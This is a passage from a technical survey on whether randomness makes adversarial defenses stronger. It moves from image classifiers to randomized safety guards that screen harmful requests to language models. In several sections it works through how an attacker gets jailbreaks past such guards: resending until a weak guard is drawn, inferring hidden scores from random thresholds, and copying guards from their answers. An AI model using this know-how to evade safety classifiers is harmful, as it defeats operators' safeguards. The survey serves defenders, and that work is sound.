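The improved attack still targeted the average, but estimated its gradient with less noise. It averaged the classifier's raw scores before computing the error. It also used momentum, which carries the direction of earlier steps into the next one and so averages over steps as well as random draws. Without momentum, the attack reduced accuracy only to 51%.

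Sitawarin and colleagues explain the role of noise with a standard result about optimization. After $T$ steps, the remaining error is on the order of

$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the gradient estimate varies from draw to draw. More randomness in the defense raises $\sigma$, and the attacker can compensate with more steps, four times as many for each doubling of $\sigma$. The result strictly holds only for simpler functions than neural networks, but it fits what happened. The attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its gains leveled off.

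Researchers disagree about whether that extra work counts as protection. NVIDIA reported that running all the attacks against BaRT took almost a year of computing time on one of its AI servers, and compared this with cryptography, which aims to make attacks require too much computation to be practical. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already rejected this reasoning, arguing that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. They have the better case here, because the work grew far too slowly to justify the comparison. Each added bit in a secret key doubles the work of guessing it, while the work of averaging out gradient noise grows only with the square of the noise. A better algorithm also sharply reduced the work, as the drop from 70.8% to 6.3% shows.

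### Where this left image defenses

By the early 2020s, randomness looked like a poor defense against attackers with full knowledge. On both image datasets in the table, the adversarially trained classifier, which used no randomness, beat the randomized one. Combining adversarial training with randomness raised accuracy to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but barely helped on Imagenette, where accuracy reached 8.7%.

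Lucas and colleagues, whose comparison of randomized smoothing came up in section 1, wrote in 2023 that the most effective defenses in practice still relied on randomness. One of these adds random noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, which tends to remove the attacker's changes as well. It kept 88% accuracy under a standard attack, compared with 67% when Lucas and colleagues made it use the same noise pattern every time. When they cycled through three noise patterns in a set order, accuracy matched that of the fully random version.

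They concluded that most of the robustness came from the cleaning step, and that designers should avoid randomness where they can. The gap between 67% and 88% suggests that variety helped, but part of the gap may come from the attack used. It was from AutoAttack, a standard set of tests that Sitawarin and colleagues had found unreliable on randomized defenses. Their own defense kept 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette under AutoAttack, far more than under plain EOT. AutoAttack's attacks usually stop as soon as the classifier mislabels an image once, which may happen by chance when the defense is randomized.

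Researchers still use the testing methods from this episode, though the defenses have not lasted. In 2025, for example, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed each attack around the language-model defense they were testing.

### What carries over to guards

As long as the operator of a randomized guard draws from the same pool with the same odds, each text $x$ has a fixed average pass probability $P(x)$ that an attacker can target, however unpredictable each draw is. This average is easier to compute than in the image case if the attacker has copies of all the guards. A pool of 200 configurations has only 200 terms, so the attacker can compute the average exactly instead of sampling from 12,528 patterns.

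The attack on 21 fixed patterns carried over poorly to the other patterns, which suggests that an attack built on only part of a guard pool could carry over poorly to the other guards. By the rule from section 1, an operator shouldn't count on the pool staying secret. But the operator can keep the guards' weights private, and EOT in its original form needs those weights to compute gradients.

Attackers can get around private weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine image defenses, including BaRT, against attackers who could only query them. In one kind of attack, the attacker trains a copy of the classifier on the defense's answers to many images, then attacks the copy. Seven of the nine defenses improved on an undefended classifier by less than 25%. Copying should work against randomness in particular, because a model trained on answers from many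 draws learns something close to their average. An attacker can also average a guard's yes-or-no answers directly, though this takes extra queries.

Gradients are much less useful for attacking text than images, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. An attacker can compute how a guard's score would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent a word, but the changed numbers may not correspond to any real word, so the attacker has to try actual replacements and check each one. The probability of passing a randomly chosen guard is also hard to increase gradually, because with eight equally likely guards it takes only nine values, and most small edits to a text leave it unchanged.

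An attacker can use the guards' scores instead, but the average score does not reliably predict the pass probability. Suppose three equally likely guards each block at a score of 0.5. A text that scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 averages 0.37, but one of the three guards blocks it. A text that scores 0.45 on all three has a higher average and always passes. The attacker therefore has to target each guard's threshold, which is harder when the thresholds are secret or random.

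The limit on changes to an image doesn't carry over to text either. An image attacker has to stay within about 8 brightness levels, and overcoming wider randomness uses up more of that allowance. A text attacker can reword the whole request, add a story around it or switch languages, but the main model must still understand the request and give a useful answer. A wording that gets past every guard in the pool may be too garbled for that, in which case the randomness has made the attack harder without any visible refusal.

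In most of these defenses, all the random patterns fed the same network. Resizing and padding could present an image in 12,528 ways, but the same classifier processed every version. The patterns therefore shared most of its weaknesses, so one image altered by an attacker could defeat them all. A pool of guards built on different models might have fewer weaknesses in common.

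## Can a random choice among classifiers beat the best single one?

An operator whose guards are built on different models may do better by choosing among them at random than by always using the best one. Game theory gives a way to calculate the gain.

In this game, the operator sets the odds of drawing each guard. The attacker knows the odds, chooses one attack and gets one attempt. An attacker who can keep trying does better, as the next section explains. An "attack" is a method of rewording harmful requests, and its probability of passing a guard is the share of those requests it gets past that guard. The game is zero-sum because any rise in the attacker's chance of success is an equal loss to the operator.

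### A game with two guards

Suppose the pool has two guards and the attacker knows two attacks, which pass with these invented probabilities.

| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Attack B | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If the operator always uses guard 1, the attacker picks A and passes with probability 0.9. If the operator always uses guard 2, the attacker picks B and passes with probability 0.7. The best fixed choice is therefore guard 2.

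Now let the operator draw guard 1 with probability $q$ and guard 2 otherwise. The two attacks pass with probabilities

$$P_A=0.9q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.7q,\qquad P_B=0.1q+0.7(1-q)=0.7-0.6q.$$

Raising $q$ makes A more successful and B less so. The attacker will use whichever attack is more likely to pass, so the operator does best where the two are equally likely, at $q=5/13\approx 0.38$. Both attacks then pass with probability about 0.47, and knowing the odds no longer helps the attacker choose between them. Game theorists call choosing at random with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy. The odds needn't be perfect. With a fair coin flip, the better attack passes with probability 0.55, which is still well below 0.7.

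The operator can't get the pass rate below 0.47 against these two attacks, because an attacker who uses A 46% of the time and B otherwise passes with probability 0.47 whichever guard the operator draws.

If someone discovers an attack C that passes each guard with probability 0.6, C also passes any random mix of the two with probability 0.6. The best attack on the best fixed guard still succeeds with probability 0.7, so the gain from randomizing shrinks from 0.23 to 0.1. Any $q$ between about 0.17 and 0.57 now achieves that gain. If C passed each guard with probability 0.7, randomizing would gain nothing. In general, if an attack passes every guard with probability at least $p$, randomizing among them can't reduce the attacker's best success rate below $p$.

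These probabilities also hold only if the attacker can't tell in advance which rewordings will work. A guard with no internal randomness always gives the same verdict on the same text, so an attacker with copies of both guards can test wordings privately before sending one. Suppose this attacker can always find a wording that passes guard 1 and another that passes guard 2, but never one that passes both. The attacker then always beats either guard alone, and beats a fair coin flip between them half the time. Against the 38% mix, the attacker succeeds 62% of the time by sending the wording that passes guard 2. With $N$ such guards drawn with equal odds, the attacker succeeds with probability $1/N$. No random draw can do better against this attacker, and reaching $1/N$ requires that no wording passes two guards.

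### The case for mixing classifiers

The two-guard game shows that a mixture can beat the best member of a given pool. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved more broadly in *Randomization matters* that, for any fixed image classifier, some mixture does better against worst-case attacks.

They first showed that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of fixed choices where neither side would want to change its own. The attacker tailors an attack to the classifier, the defender's best reply to that attack is a different classifier, and the new classifier has weaknesses of its own.

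Their mixture combines two classifiers. The defender works out the best attack on a starting classifier $h_1$, then finds the classifier $h_2$ that performs best on the attacked images. For each input, the defender uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ with probability $1-\alpha$. An attack that fools one tends to fail on the other. Mixing also exposes the defender to attacks on $h_2$, but those work only part of the time. In a small illustrated example, an attacker could flip eight points against an ordinary classifier and seven against an adversarially trained one. Against an even mixture, the attacker could always flip two of the original eight points, and could flip the other six and three new ones half the time, for an average of 6.5.

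The proof assumes that there are only two labels, that the attacker does not randomize, and that the attacker is penalized for attacking. In one version, the attacker's score is the share of images mislabeled minus $\lambda$ times the share of images changed, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Pinot and his colleagues justify the penalty as a stand-in for limited computing power or the wish to avoid detection.

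The result depends heavily on the attacker's penalty, $\lambda$. The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be larger than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. An attack that fools only $h_2$ succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$, which is less than $\lambda$, so the expected gain is smaller than the penalty. A rational attacker skips it, and the weaknesses of $h_2$ do the defender little harm. But the same condition limits the defender's gain. Attacks that fool only $h_1$ still succeed with probability $\alpha$, which is more than $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda=0.1$, their success rate falls from 100% to somewhere above 90%. As the penalty approaches zero, the mixture in the theorem turns into $h_1$ itself. An attacker who loses little from a refusal is close to that case, so the theorem offers a guard's operator little assurance unless refusals carry a large penalty.

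Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two classifiers. They trained $h_1$ by adversarial training, created adversarial images against it, and trained $h_2$ in the ordinary way on those images. The mixture used $h_1$ 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 0.55 under a 100-step gradient attack, compared with 0.42 for $h_1$ alone. It was slightly less accurate on unaltered images, at 0.80 against 0.83. The attack used EOT without sampling noise, because an attacker can compute the average over two classifiers exactly. The test looked careful by the standards that came out of the earlier image defenses.

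### When the attacker randomizes too

Pinot and colleagues left open what happens if the attacker also randomizes. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) answered this question in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* and removed the penalty on attacks.

Their opening example has points on a line. Half of the probability is at 0, with label −1. The other half has label +1 and is split evenly between positions −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −0.5, and the other only to the right of 0.5. Without an attack, each mislabels a quarter of the probability. The attacker can make either one mislabel everything by moving the points at 0 into its +1 region and the +1 points to 0.

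If the defender flips a fair coin between the two classifiers, the attacker still wins on every +1 point by moving it to 0. But the attacker must move the points at 0 either left or right, and each direction fools only one classifier, so the error under attack falls from 1 to 3/4. If the attacker always moved those points right, the defender could cut the error to 1/2 by always using the classifier immune to that move. If the attacker instead picks the direction with a fair coin, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two coin flips form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

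Meunier and his colleagues then proved that the same balance exists in general, under mild conditions on how errors are counted. The lowest error the defender can guarantee by choosing odds first equals the highest error the attacker can guarantee by choosing random attacks first:

$$\min_{\text{odds}}\ \max_{\text{attacks}}\ \text{error}\;=\;\max_{\text{attacks}}\ \min_{\text{odds}}\ \text{error}.$$

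The defender may only be able to approach the left-hand minimum, so the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria. For the finite guard game above, the equality is a much older result and explains why the operator and the attacker arrived at the same 0.47. A defender who has chosen the right odds therefore loses nothing by publishing them.

The equality shows that the best mixture is at least as good as the best fixed classifier, since always using one classifier is also a mixture, but it does not show that the best mixture is better. Finding good odds is also difficult when the defender can choose among infinitely many classifiers. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that the practical training method from the 2021 work is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, and proposes one that provably does in an idealized, continuous version.

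### The attacks that earlier tests missed

The 0.55 on CIFAR-10 did not hold up. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the standard attack on a mixture can miss adversarial images that are easy to reach.

The attack is flawed because it raises the classifiers' average error score, while the defender cares about how many of them give the wrong label. Suppose one classifier changes its answer if the attacker moves the image 0.9 units north, and another does so if the attacker moves it 0.9 units east. The attacker can move it at most 1 unit. Moving it straight north fools the first classifier, so the mixture is wrong half of the time. The averaged gradient points northeast, and moving 1 unit in that direction covers only about 0.71 units north and 0.71 east. This fools neither classifier, so the image would wrongly appear safe in the test.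 As Section 3 noted, guards have the same problem, since a text's average score can be a poor guide to its pass probability.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the averaged attack can miss in this way even with simple linear classifiers, and designed a replacement called ARC. ARC goes through the classifiers in order of how likely each is to be chosen. For each one, it adjusts the current change to the image so that it also fools that classifier, and keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. With neural networks, it repeats the cycle in small steps.

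They then rebuilt the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues with five network designs. For one called ResNet-20, the results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Classifier and attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Single adversarially trained classifier | 45.7% |
| Mixture, averaged attack | 61.1% |
| Mixture, ARC | 40.7% |

The mixture was about 15 points better than the single classifier under the old test and 5 points worse under the new one. It was also worse with every other network design and on three other image datasets. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of choosing each classifier, the mixture was always most robust when it used only the first. Repeating the old attack from ten random starting points did not expose the problem, and accuracy was slightly higher.

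They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the adversarial images made for either of the others, and almost none of those made for itself. An attacker who targeted only one network should therefore have left an even mixture of the three with an accuracy of about 58%. The averaged attack left it with 43.4%, and ARC left it with 14.9%. So most images had some change that fooled all three networks, even though changes made for one network rarely fooled the others. Testing guards by replaying attacks made for single guards could likewise underestimate how much their weaknesses overlap.

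These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes an ideal second classifier and an attacker who is penalized for changing inputs. The experiment used a trained substitute and an attacker with no such penalty. ARC's figures may still overstate the mixtures' robustness, since an attack can only give an upper bound on it. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023) identified two properties that an attack on a mixture should have, found that no existing attack had both, and proposed a new one.

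### A fixed rule that does at least as well

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when there are only two labels, every randomized classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust. A guard either blocks or passes an input, so the result applies directly.

Let $B(x)=1-P(x)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn guard blocks the text $x$. Instead of drawing one guard, the operator could run all of them, compute $B(x)$ by adding up the probabilities of drawing each guard that blocks, and block the text if $B(x)$ exceeds a cutoff $s$. Drawing a guard blocks each text with the same probability as drawing $s$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, because the chance that $s$ falls below $B(x)$ is $B(x)$.

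The attacker's best wording against the random draw is the one with the lowest $B(x)$, and the same wording is also best against every fixed cutoff. What the random draw concedes is therefore the average of what the fixed cutoffs concede:

$$\max_x P(x)=\int_0^1 \max_x\,\mathbf{1}[B(x)\le s]\,ds,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The false positive rate is an average over the cutoffs in the same way. However an operator weighs the two kinds of error against each other, the total is an average too, and at least one cutoff must do as well as the average.

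Suppose a system picks between two guards with equal odds. Any cutoff below 0.5 blocks a text if either guard does, and any cutoff from 0.5 up blocks it only if both do. Suppose also that each guard blocks a different 1% of harmless requests, and that the attacker can find a wording that passes either guard but none that passes both.

| Rule | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests blocked |
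|---|---|---|
| Draw one guard at random | 50% | 1% |
| Block if either guard blocks | 0% | 2% |
| Block only if both guards block | 100% | 0% |

The top row is the average of the other two. An operator who can tolerate one more percentage point of false positives would much prefer to block whatever either guard flags.

Meunier and colleagues' example on the line works the same way. Their coin flip between two weak classifiers has an error of 3/4, lower than that of either classifier alone. Answering +1 when either classifier does has an error of 1. Answering +1 only when both do has an error of 1/2, but the two never answer +1 together, so this rule always answers −1.

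The fixed rule isn't always practical, because it has to run every guard on every request, whereas a random draw runs only one. The theorem is also about total error, so it may not help an operator with a strict ceiling on false positives. In the table, an operator who may not exceed 1% false positives can't use the "either" rule without loosening the individual guards.

The rule for combining classifiers also matters. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that a random draw is never less robust than the weakest classifier in the pool. They also constructed a case in which averaging the classifiers' scores is less robust than using any one of them. Something similar can happen with guards. Suppose two guards block at a score of 0.5, and an attacker words two harmful requests to get past them. The first request scores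 0.9 on one guard and 0.05 on the other, and the second scores 0.05 and 0.9. Each guard alone blocks one of the requests, but both requests average 0.475, so a guard that uses the average lets both through.

### How both theorems can be true

Pinot and colleagues proved that for every fixed classifier, some mixture does better, while Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that for every mixture, some fixed classifier does at least as well. Both results can hold because they involve different fixed classifiers. The mixture beats the classifier it started from, but the fixed classifier that does at least as well as the mixture is a new one, made by combining the mixture's members. This new classifier usually lies outside the original set. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe such classifiers explicitly for random draws from a pool and for defenses that add random noise.

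The two results also differ in whether the attacker is penalized for attacking. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker, each attempt carries a penalty of 0.3, and an attack gets past one of four equally likely guards. Against a random draw it succeeds a quarter of the time, so it isn't worth launching. Against a fixed rule that it beats, it succeeds every time and is worth launching. The averaging argument fails here because randomness deters attacks as well as averaging their success across the guards. For language model guards, the closest equivalent to the penalty would be an operator banning accounts after refusals, provided that new accounts are hard to get.

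Randomness may help more when there are more than two labels. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that it can play an important role in that setting. This matters much less for a guard whose final decision is to block or pass than for a classifier that must choose among many answers.

### Seven defenses and 28 attacks

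An operator who already has a pool of guards faces the more practical problem of finding the best probability of using each one. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) worked through this for image defenses in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*.

Their pool for CIFAR-10 contained seven defenses, including two versions of BaRT, two adversarially trained networks and two networks of an unusual design. An attack made for one defense fooled another only about a fifth of the time, which suggested that a random draw would help. They ran 28 attacks, which were the best one they had for each defense and one for each of the 21 pairs. For each attack they made 1,000 adversarial images and used 800 to fill in a table of accuracies $r_{d,a}$, one for every combination of defense $d$ and attack $a$. The table has the same form as the one for the two-guard game,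 but with 196 entries instead of four.

A computer can find the best odds $w_d$ by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem:

$$\text{maximize } r\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d w_d\,r_{d,a}\ge r\ \text{ for every attack } a,\qquad \sum_d w_d=1,\quad w_d\ge 0.$$

The solution is the highest accuracy $r$ that the defender can guarantee against every attack in the table. Rathbun and his colleagues checked it on the remaining 200 images from each attack. They also let the defender draw a group of defenses that vote on the label. In a further version, the defender could reject an image when no label won the vote. They repeated all this with four defenses and ten attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset.

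| How the defender uses the pool | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defense | 45% | 11% |
| Draw one defense, equal odds | 51.6% | 18.3% |
| Draw one defense, calculated odds | 56.4% | 22.4% |
| Draw a group and vote | 63% | 24.5% |
| Draw a group, vote, and reject unclear images | 82.3% | 57.4% |

The headline gain on CIFAR-10 is 37.3 percentage points. Only about 11 of those points come from drawing a single defense at random, and giving every defense equal odds, which needs no game theory, already yields 6.6. Voting adds another 6 or 7, and rejecting unclear images adds the rest. Rejection also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, from as high as 96.2% with voting to 82.9%. The plain random draw scored about 86%, still better than the 81.9% of the most robust single defense.

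The random draw does help against these 28 attacks, though with 200 test images per attack, each accuracy is uncertain by several points. A larger weakness is that none of the attacks targeted more than two defenses at once. Rathbun and his colleagues tried their pair attack on three undefended networks, found that it left one of them with 63.3% accuracy, and concluded that it doesn't scale well beyond two. An attack that worked on the whole pool would be like attack C in the two-guard game, and ARC's success against three seemingly different networks suggests that such attacks may exist. The linear program accounts only for attacks in the table, so an operator can sensibly treat the calculated accuracy as an upper limit that falls whenever someone adds a better attack.

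### Smoothing protects the vote

Advocates of randomized defenses often cite randomized smoothing because it is the only randomized image defense with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee applies to the majority label over many noisy copies of an image.

Suppose a classifier gives the right label to a noisy copy of an image with probability $p$, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $d$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$. If $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the classifier's answers can't change much. The probability of the right label after the attack is at least

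$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the right label keeps its majority, as long as $d<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

With $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the majority label is safe against any change smaller than 0.64. If the attacker makes a change of 0.6, the formula guarantees the right label on only 53% of noisy copies, so a system that classifies one copy could be wrong 47% of the time. A vote over 101 copies could still go wrong about a quarter of the time, but a vote over 10,001 copies almost never would. The protection comes from counting enough draws to detect a small majority, so a guard that acts on one draw doesn't get it.

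A defender who takes a majority vote can reuse the same random draws for every input, as Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*. With enough draws, this fixed vote always gives the right label on almost all inputs where the randomized classifier is wrong clearly less than half the time, even under the best attack. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of changes available to the attacker, and grows quickly as the majority gets thinner.

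They tested the idea on a defense that replaces part of a network's first layer with random filters. A vote over 11 networks with filters fixed in advance kept 63.0% accuracy under a standard gradient attack, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. The fixed version had an advantage because Ahmadi and colleagues had trained each network for its own filters. Both versions did better under AutoAttack than under the gradient attack, although AutoAttack is normally a harsher test, so the absolute figures are doubtful. The comparison still agrees with what Lucas and colleagues found when they fixed the noise in smoothing.

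An operator with a small pool of guards can run them all and take a majority vote instead of drawing one at random. Suppose the pool has eight guards, each equally likely to be drawn. A harmful text that fools three of them passes a random draw 37.5% of the time and never passes a majority vote. A text that fools five passes the random draw 62.5% of the time and the vote every time. Voting is the better choice only while attackers struggle to fool half the pool at once. An operator who fears they can should lower the number of guards needed to block a text and accept the extra false positives.

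## What happens when an attacker can try a randomized guard many times?

The game in section 4 allowed one attempt, but someone who gets a refusal from a chat service can usually try again. If the operator draws a new guard for every request, each try meets a new draw. An operator can estimate how much this helps the attacker from the pass probability, written $p$ here for short. One try fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

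$$S_n=1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Pass probability | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | Average number of tries until a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 6% | 18% | 50 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 58% | 94% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | 2 |

If the guards have no internal randomness, the operator can compute a text's $p$ exactly by running each configuration on it once. This can underestimate the danger, because it covers only the attacks that the operator's own testers have found, and an attacker with a better wording has a higher $p$. It can also overestimate the danger, because an attack succeeds only if the main model gives a useful answer. If it does so half of the time, the attacker's chance per try is $p/2$.

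Resending a text doesn't help an attacker against a fixed guard that always gives the same text the same verdict. Suppose a text gets past only one guard in a pool of four. If the operator picks one guard at random and keeps it, the text has a 25% chance of passing, however often the attacker resends it. If the operator draws a new guard for each try, ten tries raise the chance to 94%. With free and unlimited tries, a pool with fresh draws eventually lets through every text that any of its guards would let through, so it protects no better than its weakest guard. In the two-guard game, the best mixture cut the attacker's chance on a single attempt from 70% to 47%, but an attacker who resends attack A until the operator draws guard 1 gets at least 90% of requests through.

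The formula needs the $p$ of a particular text. Putting in an average over many texts overstates the attacker's success. If half of an attacker's requests pass with probability 0.5 and the other half never pass, the average is 0.25, but ten tries succeed on about 50% of the requests and not 94%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success per attempt as an unknown quantity with a distribution of its own. In the simplest case, where every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that $n$ tries all fail is

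$$\int_0^1(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

At least one of ten tries then succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 99.9% if $p$ were 0.5 for every request. Early tries succeed on the easy requests, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

### The price of comparing two wordings

An attacker who wants one answer can simply keep resending. An attacker who wants a wording to reuse or share has to find out which wordings work best, and here the randomness does raise the price. One try of each wording is enough to compare them against a fixed guard. Against random draws, the attacker has to estimate two pass rates from repeated tries, and an estimate from $n$ tries has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the gap between two pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ to be twice its own standard error, the attacker needs about

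$$n\approx\frac{4\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

tries of each wording. Telling a pass rate of 50% from one of 60% takes 196, or about 200 of each. An attacker who then keeps the wording that passed more often will be right about 98% of the time.

An attacker searching for a better wording can tolerate more mistakes than that, because they can correct a wrong choice later. With 50 tries of each wording, they still pick the better one about 84% of the time. The tests also produce answers, about 100 in a 200-try test of a wording that passes half of the time. Comparing wordings with low pass rates takes more tries. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 580 tries of each, during which the worse wording would pass about a dozen times.

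Researchers have measured this effect for image classifiers that return only a label, which are similar to a guard that only answers or refuses. HopSkipJump, a standard attack on such classifiers, starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels and moves it toward the original while keeping the wrong label. To find where the label changes, it tests the halfway point between the two images, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats, so one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half.

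*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) showed that a little noise can disrupt the HopSkipJump attack. On a set of handwritten digits, randomly changing 5% of the classifier's answers raised the median image distortion HopSkipJump needed to fool it from 0.006 to 0.022 on the paper's scale. Changing 10% raised it to 0.036. Making each query three times and taking the majority answer lowered these figures to 0.007 and 0.013, but roughly tripled the number of queries.

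Their own attack estimates how noisy the answers are near the boundary and makes just enough queries to compensate. The change it needed stayed at 0.006 at both noise levels, and with 5% of answers changed it used only about a third more queries than HopSkipJump. The mathematics behind it explains why light noise is cheap to overcome. If the classifier gives the wrong one of two answers with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the image, the number of queries needed to estimate a direction equally well grows in proportion to

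$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

That is 1.2 times as many queries at 5%, 4 times as many at 25% and 100 times as many at 45%. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the attack on classifiers with random input noise, random cropping and randomly disabled units, they found "almost no extra robustness" compared with the same classifiers without randomness.

At the highest noise levels, though, the attack could need a million queries for one image. That takes a minute on an attacker's computer, but a chat service's operator should easily notice a million near-identical harmful requests. The attack also relies on changing an image's brightness smoothly, and text can't be changed smoothly, as section 3 explained. The results suggest that randomness can stop an automated search that ignores it, while a search designed for it can still succeed with more queries.

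### A random threshold can give away the score

Randomizing the threshold can tell an attacker more than a fixed threshold would. Suppose the guard draws its threshold evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 for each request, and a text has a hidden score $s$ in that range. The text passes whenever the threshold is above its score, so

$$p=\frac{0.6-s}{0.2},\qquad s=0.6-0.2\,p.$$

An attacker who sends the same text many times can measure $p$ and work out $s$. If the score is 0.5, the text passes half the time, and after 100 tries the standard error of the pass rate is 0.05. Multiplying by 0.2 gives an error of only 0.01 in the score. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the attacker would learn only that the score was at or above 0.5, however many times they tried.

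This matters because a score helps an attacker far more than a verdict does. A fixed threshold of 0.5 blocks both a text that scores 0.59 and one that scores 0.51, so someone who rewords a jailbreak and lowers its score from 0.59 to 0.51 can't tell that the change helped. Under the random threshold, the same change raises the pass rate from 5% to 45%. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues relied on scores, and a random threshold lets a patient attacker estimate them roughly even when the operator shows none.

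The pass rate reveals a text's score only when that score is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, a text always passes or never does, so the pass rate doesn't show the attacker how to change the wording. Within the range, estimating a score to within 0.01 takes a hundred tries for every wording. Telling a score of 0.50 from one of 0.48 means telling a 50% pass rate from a 60% one, which takes about 200 tries of each wording. With a narrower range, each score takes fewer tries to estimate, but fewer texts have scores inside the range.

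Even an attacker who learns nothing gains from the random threshold. A text that scores 0.55 never gets past a fixed threshold of 0.5, but it gets past the random one a quarter of the time, which gives it a 94% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. With enough tries, any text that scores below 0.6 gets through, so a persistent attacker in effect faces a fixed threshold of 0.6. Harmless users don't get the full benefit of that looser threshold, because the guard still has a 75% chance of blocking a harmless text that scores 0.55 each time they send it.

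The idea that a randomized detector can reveal information to an attacker is older than language models. Copyright owners hide faint signals, called watermarks, in pictures and recordings, and use software to detect them. An attacker who can query the software repeatedly can work out how to remove the watermark. *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors* (El Choubassi and Moulin, 2007) presents an attack that succeeds even when the detector is randomized, a defense that designers had hoped would prevent this.

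### Adding noise to the score

Some services return a score with their verdict, and an operator can add random noise to the score users see while keeping the threshold fixed. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers since 2019, against attackers who have no copy of the classifier and must estimate its gradient from queries.

The attacker estimates the gradient for a pixel by making it slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and comparing the results. If $L$ is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce and $h$ is the size of the step, the estimate is

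$$\frac{L(x+h)-L(x-h)}{2h}.$$

Reducing the step $h$ shrinks the real difference between the two readings but not the noise in them. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.001 and $h$ is 0.0001, the error in the gradient estimate has a standard deviation of about 7, which can easily be larger than the gradient. Averaging 100 readings at each point reduces it to about 0.7.

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) tested such noise on 100 ImageNet images against an attack designed to use few queries. The attack succeeded on every image without noise, on 73% with a noise variance of 0.0001, and on 2% with a variance of 0.01. A variance of 0.000001 was enough against another attack, which estimates the gradient pixel by pixel, and the paper reports that noise this small did not affect the classifier's accuracy.

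They also tried attackers who knew about the noise, averaged over 10, 50 or 100 readings, and ran for twice as many steps. Averaging didn't help an attacker who could only query the classifier, but it let one with a full copy beat the defense. *Output Randomization* (2021) reports the same result for the attacker with a copy. Khan and colleagues also warn that noise on the output does not protect against transfer, where an attacker develops an image on a different classifier and sends only the finished result.

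The query-only attackers in these tests could have taken larger steps, a simpler option that Khan and colleagues didn't try. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) added noise to the image before classifying it, rather than to the score. They found that the defense's effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the attacker's step. When both were 0.01, one standard attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But larger steps also make the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

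They then let attackers average 5 or 10 queries at each point. The table shows the attackers' success rates against a defense with noise of 0.02.

| Dataset, attack and query limit | No averaging | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random search, 10,000 queries | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient estimation, 10,000 queries | 52% | 55% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient estimation, limit raised 5 or 10 times | 52% | 64% | 66% |
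| ImageNet, random search, 10,000 queries | 65% | 80% | 83% |
| ImageNet, gradient estimation, 10,000 queries | 24% | 23% | 22% |
| ImageNet, gradient estimation, limit raised 5 or 10 times | 24% | 30% | 31% |

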